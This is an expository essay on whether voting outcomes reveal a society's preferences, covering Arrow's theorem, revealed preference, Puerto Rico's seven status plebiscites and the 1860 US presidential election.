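# Whether voting outcomes reveal what a society wants

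## What it would take for a vote to reveal a social end

Social choice theory studies how a group whose members have differing views can reach one decision, or one judgement about what would be best for them all. It covers elections, referendums and committee votes, and the welfare measures economists use to compare policies. Two Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, began it in the late eighteenth century by working out how particular voting procedures behave, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950. One of its standing problems is what a vote's result shows about the society that held it.

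After an election, many commentators describe what the people want, such as lower taxes or a harder line abroad. This treats the electorate as one person whose choice shows what that person values. The inference has three steps. First, one infers individual voters' preferences from their ballots. Second, one infers a ranking for the society as a whole from those preferences. This ranking covers at most the options on offer. Third, one infers a composite objective from the ranking. This is a single function that weighs all the society's ends against one another and that a government could maximise over every feasible option, including those nobody voted on.

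### Ballots, rankings and winners

A preference ordering is one person's ranking of the options from best to worst, with no measure of how much better one is than another. A profile is the list of everyone's orderings. The menu is the set of options voters may choose from, and a voting rule is a procedure that turns ballots into a winner.

Suppose a town of 100 voters must pick one use for an empty site. The site and its uses are invented, but the percentages come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

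| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | pool | library | car park |
| 33 | library | car park | pool |
| 33 | car park | library | pool |

Under plurality rule each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins, so the town builds a pool, although 66 of its 100 voters rank it last. The library is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. It would beat the pool by 66 to 34 and the car park by 67 to 33. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking (here three, two and one) and elects the option with the highest total. With the same rankings, the library wins with 233 points, the car park gets 199 and the pool comes last with 168.

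An observer who saw only the plurality totals of 34, 33 and 33 could not work any of this out, because those ballots record only first choices. Even those may be false. In the US presidential election of 2000, some supporters of Ralph Nader, who had little chance of winning, voted for Al Gore to help him beat George W. Bush. Other voting rules can also reward false ballots. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any non-dictatorial rule that accepts every profile, always picks a single winner and can elect at least three different options, there is some profile at which a voter does better by submitting a false ranking.

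Rankings also leave out intensity, which is how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Recording intensity requires utilities, numbers for how much each option is worth to a person. If three neighbours vote on whether to allow a late-night bar, and two would gain 1 each while the third would lose 5, the bar wins two to one and aggregate utility, the sum of everyone's gains and losses, falls by 3. If the third neighbour's loss were only 0.5, the ballots would be the same but aggregate utility would rise by 1.5. Economists say that data identify a quantity when only one value of it fits the data under the stated assumptions. A two-to-one vote does not identify even the sign of the change in aggregate utility. A voting rule's distortion measures how far its outcome can fall short of the highest possible aggregate utility in the worst case. Majority rule maximises aggregate utility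 when every voter has the same amount at stake. When stakes differ, the rule that maximises it gives each voter a weight proportional to his or her stake, according to a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. These results all assume that one neighbour's 5 and another's 1 are on a common scale. Any person's numbers can be stretched or shrunk without changing that person's ranking, so comparing the size of gains between people needs a further assumption.

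### From one shopper to a community

Economists use a standard method, called revealed preference, to infer what people want from what they choose. If a shopper takes tea from a shelf that also holds coffee and juice, the choice reveals a preference for tea over both. The method only compares the chosen item with the others on the menu, so the purchase does not show how the shopper ranks coffee against juice, or where cocoa, which the shop did not stock, would rank. Later choices from other menus fill in more of the ranking, but some gaps may remain. *Empirical welfare economics* (2025) notes that, for a single agent choosing from finite menus, the revealed ranking would in principle be incomplete even after chaining together every comparison (tea over coffee, coffee over juice, therefore tea over juice).

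The method also requires some idea of what the chooser is trying to do. In a stock example, a dinner guest declines the last apple in a bowl but takes one when there are two, because it is rude to take the last. Someone who didn't know that norm would see her prefer nothing to an apple and then an apple to nothing. The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. One can usually guess at these for a shopper, but for an electorate they are what the method is meant to find.

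In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow compared a community to a shopper whose wants stay constant while prices and income vary. Three voters must choose repeatedly among options such as disarmament, cold war and hot war, and sometimes one is unavailable. For Arrow, the community behaves rationally if it ranks the options once and for all, then picks the highest-ranked option available on each occasion. The natural way to find that ranking is to put one option above another whenever a majority prefers it.

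Now let voter 1 rank disarmament above cold war above hot war. Voter 2 ranks cold war first, then hot war, then disarmament. Voter 3 ranks hot war first, then disarmament, then cold war. Majority voting gives these results:

| Menu | Majority choice |
|---|---|
| disarmament, cold war | disarmament, 2 to 1 |
| cold war, hot war | cold war, 2 to 1 |
| disarmament, hot war | hot war, 2 to 1 |
| all three | none: one first place each |

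No ranking fits the first three rows, because whichever option is put at the top, two of the three voters prefer some other option to it. If the community votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so the result depends on who sets the agenda. Arrow thought this mattered in practice, because deliberative bodies mostly work through successive pairwise votes. He saw the pattern in how then-recent Congresses handled federal aid to education, where the choices were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

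If we declare a three-way tie, which seems fair given the symmetry of the profile, the community's attitude to two options will depend on whether a third is available. The community will be indifferent between disarmament and cold war while hot war is possible, but will prefer disarmament by two to one once hot war is ruled out.

How often such cycles occur depends on the profile. If every possible profile were equally likely, cycles would be probable in large electorates, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. The best-known condition for ruling out cycles comes from the Scottish economist Duncan Black. Suppose that the options lie along a line and that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Then, with an odd number of voters, no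 cycle can occur, and the favourite of the voter in the middle is the Condorcet winner. Arrow's third voter breaks this condition by ranking hot war first, disarmament second, and cold war, the halfway position, last. If that voter had the more ordinary ranking of hot war, cold war, disarmament, there would be no cycle, because cold war would beat both of the others and hot war would beat disarmament.

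Other disputes have no such line. Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), gives the example of dividing a cake among three people who each want only a bigger slice. Any division loses by majority vote to one that takes a little from one person and shares it between the other two, and so on without end. Questions of who gets what have this problem, and budgets involve many of them. Cohen's lecture notes, *Social Choice*, describe a similar result for options that vary continuously in two dimensions, such as spending on guns and spending on butter. Almost every option loses to some other, and a chain of majority votes can lead from any starting point to any other point, even one that everybody likes less.

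### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with majority rule, and some better procedure would always yield a ranking. Arrow's theorem closes off that hope, on certain conditions. It concerns social welfare functions, which in his framework are rules that turn each profile into a ranking of the options for society as a whole. In its later and now standard form the theorem has five conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every logically possible profile of complete and transitive individual orderings.
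- Ordering: the social ranking is also complete, so that it compares every pair of options, and transitive, so that it contains no cycle.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x strictly above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y, and not on their views of any third option.
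- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preference between any two options becomes society's preference at every profile, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people. In his 1950 version, he derived the Pareto condition from independence and two other conditions instead of assuming it. One was that an option does not fall in society's ranking when it rises in people's rankings. The other was that no social preference holds regardless of what anyone thinks.

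Each familiar voting procedure violates at least one of the conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except ordering, because it can produce cycles. A rule that ranks x above y only when everybody agrees never produces a cycle, but it leaves most pairs unranked. Plurality and the Borda count always produce a ranking, but they violate independence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with fifteen voters and four candidates, z beats x on the Borda count by 52 points to 51. One voter who prefers x to z then moves x above her old favourite and z below the fourth candidate. Now x beats z by 52 to 51, even though no voter has changed her preference between the two.

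Arrow defended independence with a different sort of example, an election in which a candidate dies after the ballots are in. He argued that the dead candidate's name should be struck out and the rest counted, and that the winner among the living should not depend on the date of the death. He gave a small election in which a points system fails this test. Two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. If a first place earns four points, a second three, and so on down to one, x beats z by 10 points to 8. Remove y, whom all three voters rank below x, and x and z tie. This is a good example against points systems, but it shows what happens when a candidate is removed. The formal condition keeps the set of candidates fixed and lets opinions of the other candidates change, so someone could accept the argument about the dead candidate and still doubt the condition.

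Many doubt that Arrow's independence condition should apply when the aim is to judge welfare rather than to count votes. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that logical positivism led Arrow to impose independence on every ethical method of aggregation, and persuaded the profession to treat his theorem as a disturbing paradox. Positivism ruled out information about strength of preference on the ground that nobody could observe it. But when a voter ranks four candidates, the number she places between x and z may faintly indicate how much the choice between them matters to her. The Borda count violates independence because it uses this information.

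Arrow wrote that some preference profiles produce the paradox, not that it must occur. On its face, his theorem therefore shows less than the political scientist William Riker thought when he took it as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. An electorate whose opinions lie along a single line, for example, has a coherent majority ranking. But no rule can guarantee such a ranking in advance, so anyone who claims that a particular vote reflects a social ranking needs to know something about that electorate's profile as well as who won.

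### Whether a society is the kind of thing that prefers

Cohen distinguishes two meanings of "social preference". It can be a ranking that officials or citizens use to judge policies. It can also be the product of an institution, in which case "society prefers x to y" means only that the institution does not select y when x is also available. The second meaning is revealed preference applied to a parliament or an electorate instead of a shopper.

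The economist James Buchanan objected to both in 1954, in an article that Levi (1982) quotes at length in *Conflict and Social Agency*. Buchanan presents a choice between two philosophies. In the first, only individuals have ends, so the question of whether society is rational cannot arise, since "a social value scale as such simply does not exist." In the second, society is a being with values of its own, and one may ask whether it acts rationally, but only as judged by those values and not by its citizens'. On this account, Arrow borrowed from both philosophies by building society's values out of its citizens' and then testing society for rationality as if those values were its own.

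Buchanan and Gordon Tullock held to the first philosophy in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *Individual Rationality in Social Choice* treats a group decision as the result of combining separate individual choices under an agreed rule, and finds no reason to expect such results to show any order. Their example is municipal police. If a citizen votes to spend money on policemen, one can infer that she would vote for more of them if their wages fell. Her neighbour may think the town has enough. The town's decision combines their choices under some rule, so it does not directly indicate anything about either of them, or even about the average citizen. Buchanan did not regret this disorder. As Cohen reports the argument, requiring consistency would favour fixed majorities over shifting coalitions of minorities, and would make it harder for a society to try a policy for a while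 and then replace it.

Arrow replied in the 1963 second edition of his book that people may agree on a rule for social decisions out of convenience and necessity, without treating its outcomes as anyone's evaluations. Levi found this evasive, since Arrow still required the outcomes to maximise a ranking. Levi preferred to answer Buchanan directly. He argued that economists already treat families and firms as choosers with preferences, and that no one thinks it contradictory for a person to aim at the welfare of others. If a person can do that, so can an institution, and its ranking would still be its own even though it depended on its members' interests.

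Levi seems right on the point of logic, but showing that a group could be an agent doesn't show that it is one. Levi grants that not every group acts as an agent, and that those that do may not do so all the time. A cabinet that follows a published plan for years is a fair candidate, and a stronger one than an electorate that votes once every four years on options chosen by political parties. Levi also raises a more fundamental doubt than Buchanan's, which is that a rational chooser may not need to settle all conflicts among its values before it acts. A person torn between career and family may take a job without having decided that career matters more. If societies sometimes choose in that state, even a genuine social choice may have no complete ranking behind it.

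Giving up social rationality does not remove Arrow's problem, because Sen proved an extension of the theorem that imposes no condition of internal consistency on society's choices. A society needs both rules for reaching decisions and judgements of how well its members are doing, and Sen responded to the problem by separating these two tasks, which Arrow had handled with one framework. Sen considers voting entirely natural for elections, referendums and committees, but unsuitable for judging how well people are doing, for two reasons. First, voting leaves out people who stay at home, though their welfare matters as much as anyone's. He cites the low turnout of African Americans and their weak representation in national politics. Second, even with full turnout, a ballot lets each person rank the options but gives no direct way of comparing one person's gain with another's loss.

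Comparisons of well-being between people need not be precise. Sen remarks that few people would hesitate to accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. If we can compare how well off different people are, even only as better or worse, some rules satisfy all of Arrow's requirements. Arrow's impossibility result still holds if each person's utility is measured numerically but cannot be compared with anyone else's. The missing information is therefore how well off people are relative to one another, which more elaborate rankings from each voter would not supply.

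### From a ranking to an objective

The third step of the inference calls for an objective that extends beyond the menu, and a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 describes the form it might take. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) summarises the theorem as showing that the only way to aggregate individual preferences that has certain desirable properties is to make social utility a weighted average of individual utilities, which for n people means maximising w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ. Every person, and society as well, must rank both gambles and sure outcomes by expected utility, and society must be indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Ballots record no choices between gambles, which are what give each person's utilities their scale. They do not fix the weights either. Multiplying one person's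 utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the sum unchanged, so the weights depend on a comparison between people that has to come from somewhere other than the ballots. The theorem also assumes that society already has a coherent ranking, so it cannot be evidence that any actual electorate has one. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey also object that welfare analysis on Harsanyi's pattern may overlook how utility is distributed.

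A more modest approach is to test whether public decisions are consistent with some objective. Shapiro's *Revealed public preference and social utility* (1978) considers an unusual voting rule in which each voter demands some quantity of each public good and the government provides the mean. Because averages change smoothly with prices and incomes, Shapiro could use the theory of consumer demand to examine when a single social utility function would generate the amounts provided. He used integrability conditions, which a consumer's purchases must satisfy if they come from maximising a utility function. He derived necessary conditions for a social utility function to exist under this rule, and they restrict individual voters' preferences.

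An example shows why averaging can fail such a test. One integrability condition requires that, after compensation for lost income, a rise in the price of parks affect the demand for roads exactly as a rise in the price of roads affects the demand for parks. When the price of parks rises, the adjustment for compensation in each voter's demand for roads is the amount of parks she wants multiplied by the share of an extra pound she would spend on roads. Suppose Ann wants 10 units of parks and would spend none of an extra pound on roads, while Bob wants 2 units of parks and would spend half of it on roads. The mean of the two products is 0.5, but an observer who sees only the averages multiplies 6 units by a quarter and gets 1.5. If Ann and Bob want equal amounts of roads, using averages causes no error in the adjustment for a rise in the price of roads. The symmetry therefore fails for the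 averages even when it holds for Ann and for Bob, and no single utility function fits. The problem would not arise if Ann and Bob divided an extra pound in the same way.

Private markets need similarly special conditions. *Revealed Preference and Aggregation* (Shafer 1977) shows that total demand satisfies the usual axioms of revealed preference if each individual's demand does, provided that the distribution of income stays fixed and each person's purchases of every good rise in proportion to income. Few rich households buy bread in proportion to their income. Both results also concern people who respond to many different prices with exact quantities, which gives a demand curve to test, whereas a voter in an ordinary election only picks one of two or three packages at one set of taxes.

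## Puerto Rico's seven status votes: changing the options on the ballot

Puerto Rico has voted seven times since 1967 on what its relationship with the United States should be, and the options have changed almost every time. An ordinary election records only one choice from one set of options, so these votes offer an unusual chance to check whether an electorate's choices are as consistent as one person's would be.

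The check relies on a consistency condition that revealed preference needs. Someone who chooses an option from a large menu must also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. A shopper who takes tea from a shelf of tea, coffee and juice should still take tea after the juice has sold out. If she switches to coffee, no fixed ranking can explain both purchases. If the tea sells out, however, the condition allows her to take anything. (This is not Arrow's independence condition, which concerns a fixed menu.)

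The United States acquired Puerto Rico from Spain in 1898. Puerto Ricans are US citizens, but residents of the island do not vote for president, have no voting member of Congress and typically pay no federal income tax on island earnings. The island adopted its own constitution in 1952 and has since called itself a commonwealth, but it remains a US territory. Changing its status would require an act of Congress. Among the main parties, the Popular Democratic Party (PPD) defends commonwealth, the New Progressive Party (PNP) wants statehood and the Independence Party (PIP) wants independence. Some in the PPD want an "enhanced" commonwealth, somewhere between a territory and a state, which the US Justice Department considers unconstitutional. Another option is free association, which means independence with a negotiated pact like Palau's with the United States.

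In *Puerto Rico's seven status plebiscites*, Pantojas-García (2026) lists the ballot options and turnout for all seven votes and notes that PNP governments organised the last six. Ballotpedia's *Puerto Rico Statehood, Independence, or Free Association Referendum (2024)* gives the elections commission's results for 1967 and 1993. Most of the later figures come from the commission or the Congressional Research Service.

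| Year | Government | Options | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | PPD | commonwealth, statehood, independence | 66% | commonwealth 60.4%, statehood 39.0%, independence 0.6% |
| 1993 | PNP | commonwealth, statehood, independence | 74% | commonwealth 48.9%, statehood 46.6%, independence 4.5% |
| 1998 | PNP | "territorial" commonwealth, free association, statehood, independence, none of the above | 71% | none of the above 50.3%, statehood 46.5%, independence 2.5%, free association 0.3%, commonwealth 0.1% |
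| 2012 | PNP | keep the current status, yes or no; then statehood, "sovereign free associated state" or independence | 77% | no 54.0%, yes 46.0%; then statehood 61.2%, free associated state 33.3%, independence 5.5% |
| 2017 | PNP | statehood, free association/independence, current territorial status | 23% | statehood 97.2%, free association/independence 1.5%, current status 1.3% |
| 2020 | PNP | immediate statehood, yes or no | 52% | yes 52.5%, no 47.5% |
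| 2024 | PNP | statehood, free association, independence | 64% | statehood 58.6%, free association 29.6%, independence 11.8% |

The 1998 shares are of all ballots cast. The others leave out blank ballots.

### 1967 to 1998: commonwealth, then "none of the above"

The PPD government held the 1967 vote under pressure from its rivals, and commonwealth won easily. The result led to the founding of the PNP, which took power at the next election. In 1993 a PNP government put options with the same three names on the ballot. Commonwealth won again, but by only 38,000 votes and without a majority.

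For the 1998 vote, the island's legislature wrote new definitions based on Supreme Court rulings and a bill that the US House had passed by a single vote. The ballot split commonwealth into two options, one that stressed that the island was a territory and another, free association, that was close to independence. The PPD rejected the official definition of commonwealth. *The Results of the 1998 Puerto Rico Plebiscite* (Young and Miller, 1999), a report by the leaders of the House committee that handled the issue, says the party campaigned for a definition that was not on the ballot and contained principles the committee had already rejected. The party told its supporters to mark "none of the above". Pantojas-García says a court ordered that fifth option onto the ballot, while Young and Miller say the legal challenges ended without judicial intervention.

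Commonwealth fell from 826,326 votes in 1993 to 993 in 1998, when "none of the above" received 787,900. It is unlikely that nearly all of commonwealth's supporters had changed their minds in five years. The option had the same name, but PPD supporters no longer recognised its description as the commonwealth they supported. If Congress took "none of the above" literally and did nothing, Puerto Rico would remain a territory, which is roughly what the option with 993 votes described, so voters were choosing between descriptions as much as between outcomes.

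The PNP governor argued that statehood had won because "none of the above" was not an alternative. Excluding it gives statehood 94% of the remaining votes. Young and Miller called the vote inconclusive.

### 2012: half a million blank answers

A PNP legislature authorised the 2012 ballot, which first asked whether Puerto Rico should keep its present territorial status. It then asked all voters, whatever their first answer, to choose between statehood, independence and a "sovereign free associated state". The second question did not offer the current status as an option. The PPD asked its supporters to vote yes to the current status and leave the second question blank.

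Garrett (2013), in *Puerto Rico’s Political Status and the 2012 Plebiscite*, a Congressional Research Service report, gives the certified figures. There were 1,363,854 answers to the question about alternatives, and statehood received 61.16% of them, or 834,191 votes. Another 498,604 ballots left that question blank. Counting those as well gives

834,191 ÷ (1,363,854 + 498,604) = 44.8%.

The island's next legislature, which had a PPD majority, used a slightly larger total and put statehood at 44.4%. Statehood led the other alternatives by either count, but it had a majority only without the blank ballots.

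Garrett cautions that nobody can tell what a voter meant by a blank answer, but the 2020 vote gives some indication. That ballot asked for a yes or no to statehood, so opponents had a box to mark. The Puerto Rico State Elections Commission's *Certificación Resultado Preliminar de las Elecciones Generales* (2020) lists only 31,932 blank ballots, or 2.6% of the ballots marked or left blank, compared with 26.8% in 2012. Some people always skip a question through indifference or confusion, but there is no obvious reason why ten times as many should have done so in 2012, so most of the 2012 blanks were probably protests against the options offered.

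The 54% who voted against the current status, to 46% in favor, included supporters of three different alternatives. The result therefore doesn't show that voters preferred statehood to the current status, although many commentators read it that way. An option can lose to its alternatives combined and still beat each of them in a direct vote. Suppose that 40 of the 54 points came from people who wanted statehood and 14 from people who wanted some form of sovereignty. If 5 of those 14 would rather keep the current status than become a state, the current status beats statehood by 51 to 49 in a direct vote.

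The published totals don't show how a single ballot with all four options would have gone either. Suppose the current status was the first choice of all of the about 828,000 people who voted to keep it. If all of statehood's 834,191 votes came from people who had voted against keeping it, statehood and the current status would have been almost tied. But the totals are also consistent with nearly all of statehood's votes coming from people who had voted to keep the current status and were naming a second choice, in which case statehood was the first choice of only a few thousand. That extreme is absurd, since statehood's supporters had every reason to vote against the current status, but ruling it out takes knowledge of the parties. Both questions were on the same sheet, so counting each combination of answers would have settled much of this.

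### 2017 to 2024: a boycott, a yes-or-no vote and a House bill

In 2017 the PNP government's original ballot offered only statehood and free association/independence. The government argued that voters had rejected the current territorial status in 2012. The Justice Department, which had to approve the ballot before the island could use $2.5 million of federal money for the vote, wrote that the 2012 results did not justify leaving that status out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Political Status of Puerto Rico* (2022), the legislature then added it "under protest".

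The PIP had planned to take part in the hope of defeating statehood, but it withdrew once the current status, which it regarded as colonial, was added to the ballot. The PPD also boycotted the vote and called for a new plebiscite law. Adding an option had therefore also changed who was choosing, whereas revealed preference assumes that the chooser stays the same.

About 518,000 of 2.3 million registered voters took part. If turnout had matched the 77% of 2012, roughly 1.25 million more people would have voted. Statehood's share could then have been anywhere from 29%, if they had all opposed it, to 99%, if they had all supported it. The Puerto Rico State Elections Commission's *Certificación Preliminar Plebiscito para La Descolonización Inmediata de Puerto Rico* (2017) lists 502,801 votes for statehood, some 330,000 fewer than in 2012. Many supporters presumably stayed home too because statehood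 was certain to win, so it would be wrong to count every nonvoter as an opponent.

The 2020 ballot asked whether Congress should admit Puerto Rico immediately as a state. Garrett (2024), in *Political Status of Puerto Rico*, puts the yes vote at 52.5%. The commission's preliminary count put it at 52.3%, or 51.0% if blank ballots are included in the total. This is the statehood camp's best result, because opponents could vote against statehood and it won a majority with or without the blank ballots. However, the vote took place during the pandemic, and only about half of registered voters took part. Pantojas-García also reports that the opposition parties either called for blank ballots or let their supporters decide what to do.

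In 2024 the governor, Pedro Pierluisi of the PNP, called the vote by executive order. The Government of Puerto Rico's *Boletín Administrativo Núm. OE-2024-016* (2024) gives its purpose as implementing the petition for statehood made in the 2020 vote. The ballot took its options and definitions from a bill in the US House, and once again voters could not choose the current status. The Puerto Rico State Elections Commission's official sample ballot, *Plebiscito sobre las alternativas de estatus de la Puerto Rico Status Act* (2024), defined free association as sovereignty with a pact that either side could end at will, and birth on the island would no longer confer US citizenship by itself. These terms were very different from commonwealth, so PPD supporters had no close substitute. Both the PPD and the PIP called for blank ballots. Pantojas-García puts blanks at 15% and gives statehood's share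 with blanks included as 49.1% in one place and 48.3% in another, both just under half.

The Puerto Rico State Elections Commission's *Certificación de Desacuerdo* (2025) records that counting machines swapped the votes for independence and free association in 2024. The commission had to work out which polling stations had used machines before it could publish corrected figures. Ballotpedia's results still have the two options reversed.

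### Whether the choices are inconsistent

The change of winner between 1998 and 2024 doesn't violate the consistency condition, because "none of the above", which won in 1998, was not on the 2024 ballot. A person who ranked the PPD's version of commonwealth first, statehood second and the two forms of sovereignty below them could have chosen "none of the above" in 1998 and statehood in 2024.

The 1993 and 2020 results conflict if a "no" to statehood counts as a vote for commonwealth. On that reading, commonwealth won in 1993, when the ballot had three options, but lost in 2020, when the only other option was statehood. The 2017 result also conflicts with 1993, because statehood beat the current status with almost the same options on the ballot.

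The electorate could violate the condition even if every voter was consistent. In the town that had to choose a use for its empty site, the pool won a three-way plurality vote but would have lost to the library in a two-way vote. Commonwealth won 60% of the vote in 1967, so it would have beaten either rival alone if the same people had voted the same way. In 1993 it won without a majority, so independence supporters might have given statehood a majority in a two-way vote. But about three-quarters of them would have had to prefer statehood to commonwealth, which seems unlikely for people who wanted to leave the United States.

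The conflict more likely comes from changes in the definitions, in who voted or in what people thought. Commonwealth in 1993, for example, was not the same option as a "no" in 2020. Puerto Rico Report's *Puerto Rico's Plebiscites*, a page on a pro-statehood site, notes that even the Congressional Research Service had to add footnotes to its chart of past votes to explain what "commonwealth" meant each time.

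Turnout fell from 74% in 1993 to little more than half in 2020. Multiplying Pantojas-García's turnout figures by statehood's share of all ballots gives the proportion of registered voters who chose statehood, which was about 34% in 1993, when it lost, and about 31% in 2024, when it won. Across the seven votes this proportion stayed between 22% and 34%, while the official share ranged from 39% to 97%. Much of the variation in the official share came from what statehood's opponents did.

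Opinion changed as well. Between 1967 and 1993, support for commonwealth fell 11 points even though the names on the ballot stayed the same and turnout rose. That is hard to explain unless some people had changed their minds or younger voters thought differently. Voters had good reasons to change their views again after 1993, because the island suffered a financial crisis and Congress responded with a special oversight law. Someone who voted for commonwealth in 1993 and statehood in 2020 may have thought the old arrangement had stopped working. That switch would still be consistent, because the condition applies only while preferences stay fixed.

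The options on the ballot, their definitions and the electorate often changed together across the seven votes. The results therefore don't reveal a stable ranking, but they don't show that Puerto Ricans choose inconsistently either.

### How each camp reads the figures

Statehood supporters count four wins in a row. In October 2026 Governor Jenniffer González of the PNP signed a formal request for admission and, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Puerto Rico governor formally requests US statehood* (2026), said it reflected the wishes Puerto Ricans had expressed in earlier votes. Puerto Rico Report's *Puerto Rico 2024 Election Results Certified at Last* argues that US elections never count blank ballots, because a blank cannot show what a voter wants, and that the 2024 ballot warned voters of this. Excluding blanks is a fair way to decide who won, but it makes the result weaker evidence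 of what the electorate wants, since the blanks probably came disproportionately from people whose preferred option was missing. *Congress Must Act & Resolve Puerto Rico’s Political Status* (2025), from PR51st, another statehood site, interprets the 58.61% for statehood as a rejection of the current status. Nobody could vote for the current status in 2024, so the same reasoning would make a vote for any option a rejection of it.

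The commonwealth camp counts blank ballots in the total and finds no majority for statehood in 2012 or 2024. After the 2017 vote, Aníbal Acevedo Vilá, a former PPD governor, said a 97% win was "the kind of result you get in a one-party regime". The camp can also point out that the same voters elected a PPD governor in 2012. Its weak point is that the option many of its members want may not be available. According to Puerto Rico Report, some US senators have mocked commonwealth as "the free beer and barbecue option". There is a good case for keeping an option off the ballot if Congress could not lawfully grant it, but that case does not apply to the current status, which Puerto Rico already has.

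The independence camp holds that a colonial status isn't a legitimate option even if voters choose it, so the PIP left the 2017 vote when the current status was added to the ballot. Independence supporters used the argument about denominators long before the PPD did. In the 1952 referendum on the commonwealth constitution, 88% of those who voted said yes, and nationalists replied that this was only 48% of registered voters. By that standard, no option has won a majority in any of the seven votes since. The camp can also point to growing support for independence, from 0.6% in 1967 to 11.8% of marked ballots in 2024. Some of that growth may reflect the lack of a commonwealth option, but the PIP's candidate for governor came second with 31% in the same election.

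### What a clean test would need

A clean test would have the same people choose from different sets of options at about the same time, with the definitions held fixed. The simplest way is to ask each voter to rank all the options, including the current status. The rankings would show what the electorate would choose from any smaller set of them, and nobody would need to leave the ballot blank because an option was missing. The parties would have to agree on the definitions in advance, and Congress would have to commit to acting on the result, since people may use an advisory vote to send a message instead of choosing an outcome. Pantojas-García thinks only one proposal, a 1989 Senate bill that never passed, has met the conditions for a meaningful vote.

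Since 2014, $2.5 million in federal money has been available for another vote, but Delgado (2026) reports in *Siete medidas del Senado han perseguido sin éxito convocar a un plebiscito* that Puerto Rico has never used it. Darren Soto, a Democratic congressman, plans to propose a federal referendum in 2027. According to *In 2027, Darren Soto will renew efforts to hold a federal referendum* (Delgado, 2026), it would offer statehood, free association and independence, the same options as in 2024.

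Researchers could run the test sooner with a survey. An October 2026 poll included the current status as an option, and *Puerto Rico voters back statehood but sour on González-Colón, Pasquines poll finds* (Velez Gonzalez, 2026) reports 56.0% for statehood and 20.7% for the current status. If that is right, statehood would win even with the current status on the ballot. But the news site Pasquines opened the poll to any resident who wanted to take part (Velez Gonzalez, 2026, *The October 2026 Elections Territorial Poll*), so its respondents may not be typical. Ostfeld, Rivera Burgos and colleagues (2026), in *Puerto Rico Public Opinion*, had a better sample for this purpose: 1,266 adults from randomly selected households, including people who don't vote, though only 19% of those approached responded. Researchers could give half of such a sample a ballot with the current status on it and the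 other half a ballot without it. With 633 people in each half, statehood's lead over free association would have to differ by about ten points between the halves for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

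## The US presidential election of 1860: one electorate, several possible winners

The US presidential election of 1860 lets us change only the voting rule while holding the voters and candidates fixed, whereas Puerto Rico's votes differed from one another in several ways at once. Abraham Lincoln won with less than 40% of the popular vote. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker estimated how voters had ranked all four candidates and found that other rules would have elected other presidents. He used the case to argue that elections do not reveal a popular will.

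### Four candidates and one recorded choice

The main issue was whether slavery could spread into the western territories. Lincoln's Republicans opposed its spread. The Democrats split. Stephen Douglas wanted each territory to decide by local vote, while a pro-slavery wing walked out of the party's convention and nominated John Breckinridge. John Bell's Constitutional Union Party, led mostly by former Whig elder statesmen, avoided the subject. The popular vote below comes from *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?* (Tabarrok and Spector, 1999), and the electoral votes come from the National Archives' *1860 Electoral College Results*. Nearly every state gave all its electoral votes to the candidate who came first there.

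| Candidate | Party | Popular vote | Electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | Republican | 39.8% | 180 |
| Douglas | Democratic (northern) | 29.4% | 12 |
| Breckinridge | Democratic (southern) | 18.2% | 72 |
| Bell | Constitutional Union | 12.6% | 39 |

A candidate needed 152 electoral votes to win. Douglas came second in the popular vote but last in the electoral college, because his support was spread across the country while support for Breckinridge and Bell was concentrated in the South and the border states.

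These totals show only a small part of what Americans thought. Women and nearly all Black Americans, including about four million enslaved people, could not vote. The parties printed their own ballots and handed them out at the polls, and no candidate had a slate of electors in every state, so the available choices depended on where a voter lived. In New York and New Jersey, Lincoln's opponents tried joint slates, and a vote for one of those did not show which opponent the voter liked best. No ballot recorded a second choice, and there were hardly any opinion polls, so anyone who wants voters' full rankings has to estimate them.

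### Three estimates of the rankings

Riker estimated how each candidate's voters would have ranked the other three. The largest group, an estimated 30% of the electorate, ranked Lincoln first, then Bell, Douglas and Breckinridge. With these rankings, Lincoln wins under plurality rule, Douglas wins the Borda count, and Bell wins if everyone votes for two candidates. Pairwise majority votes produce a cycle in which Lincoln beats Bell, Bell beats Douglas and Douglas beats Lincoln.

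In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political theorist Gerry Mackie tries to refute Riker. He disputes Riker's 1860 profile, which makes Bell the second choice of about three-quarters of Lincoln's voters. *1860 and Electoral Systems* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2008) relates his objection that Bell took only about 2% of the vote in the states Lincoln carried. This makes three-quarters look high, though it does not prove Riker wrong, because a compromise candidate can be many people's second choice and few people's first. In the chapter *Antebellum politics concluded*, Mackie offers his own reconstruction, in which Douglas wins under every rule Mackie tries except plurality.

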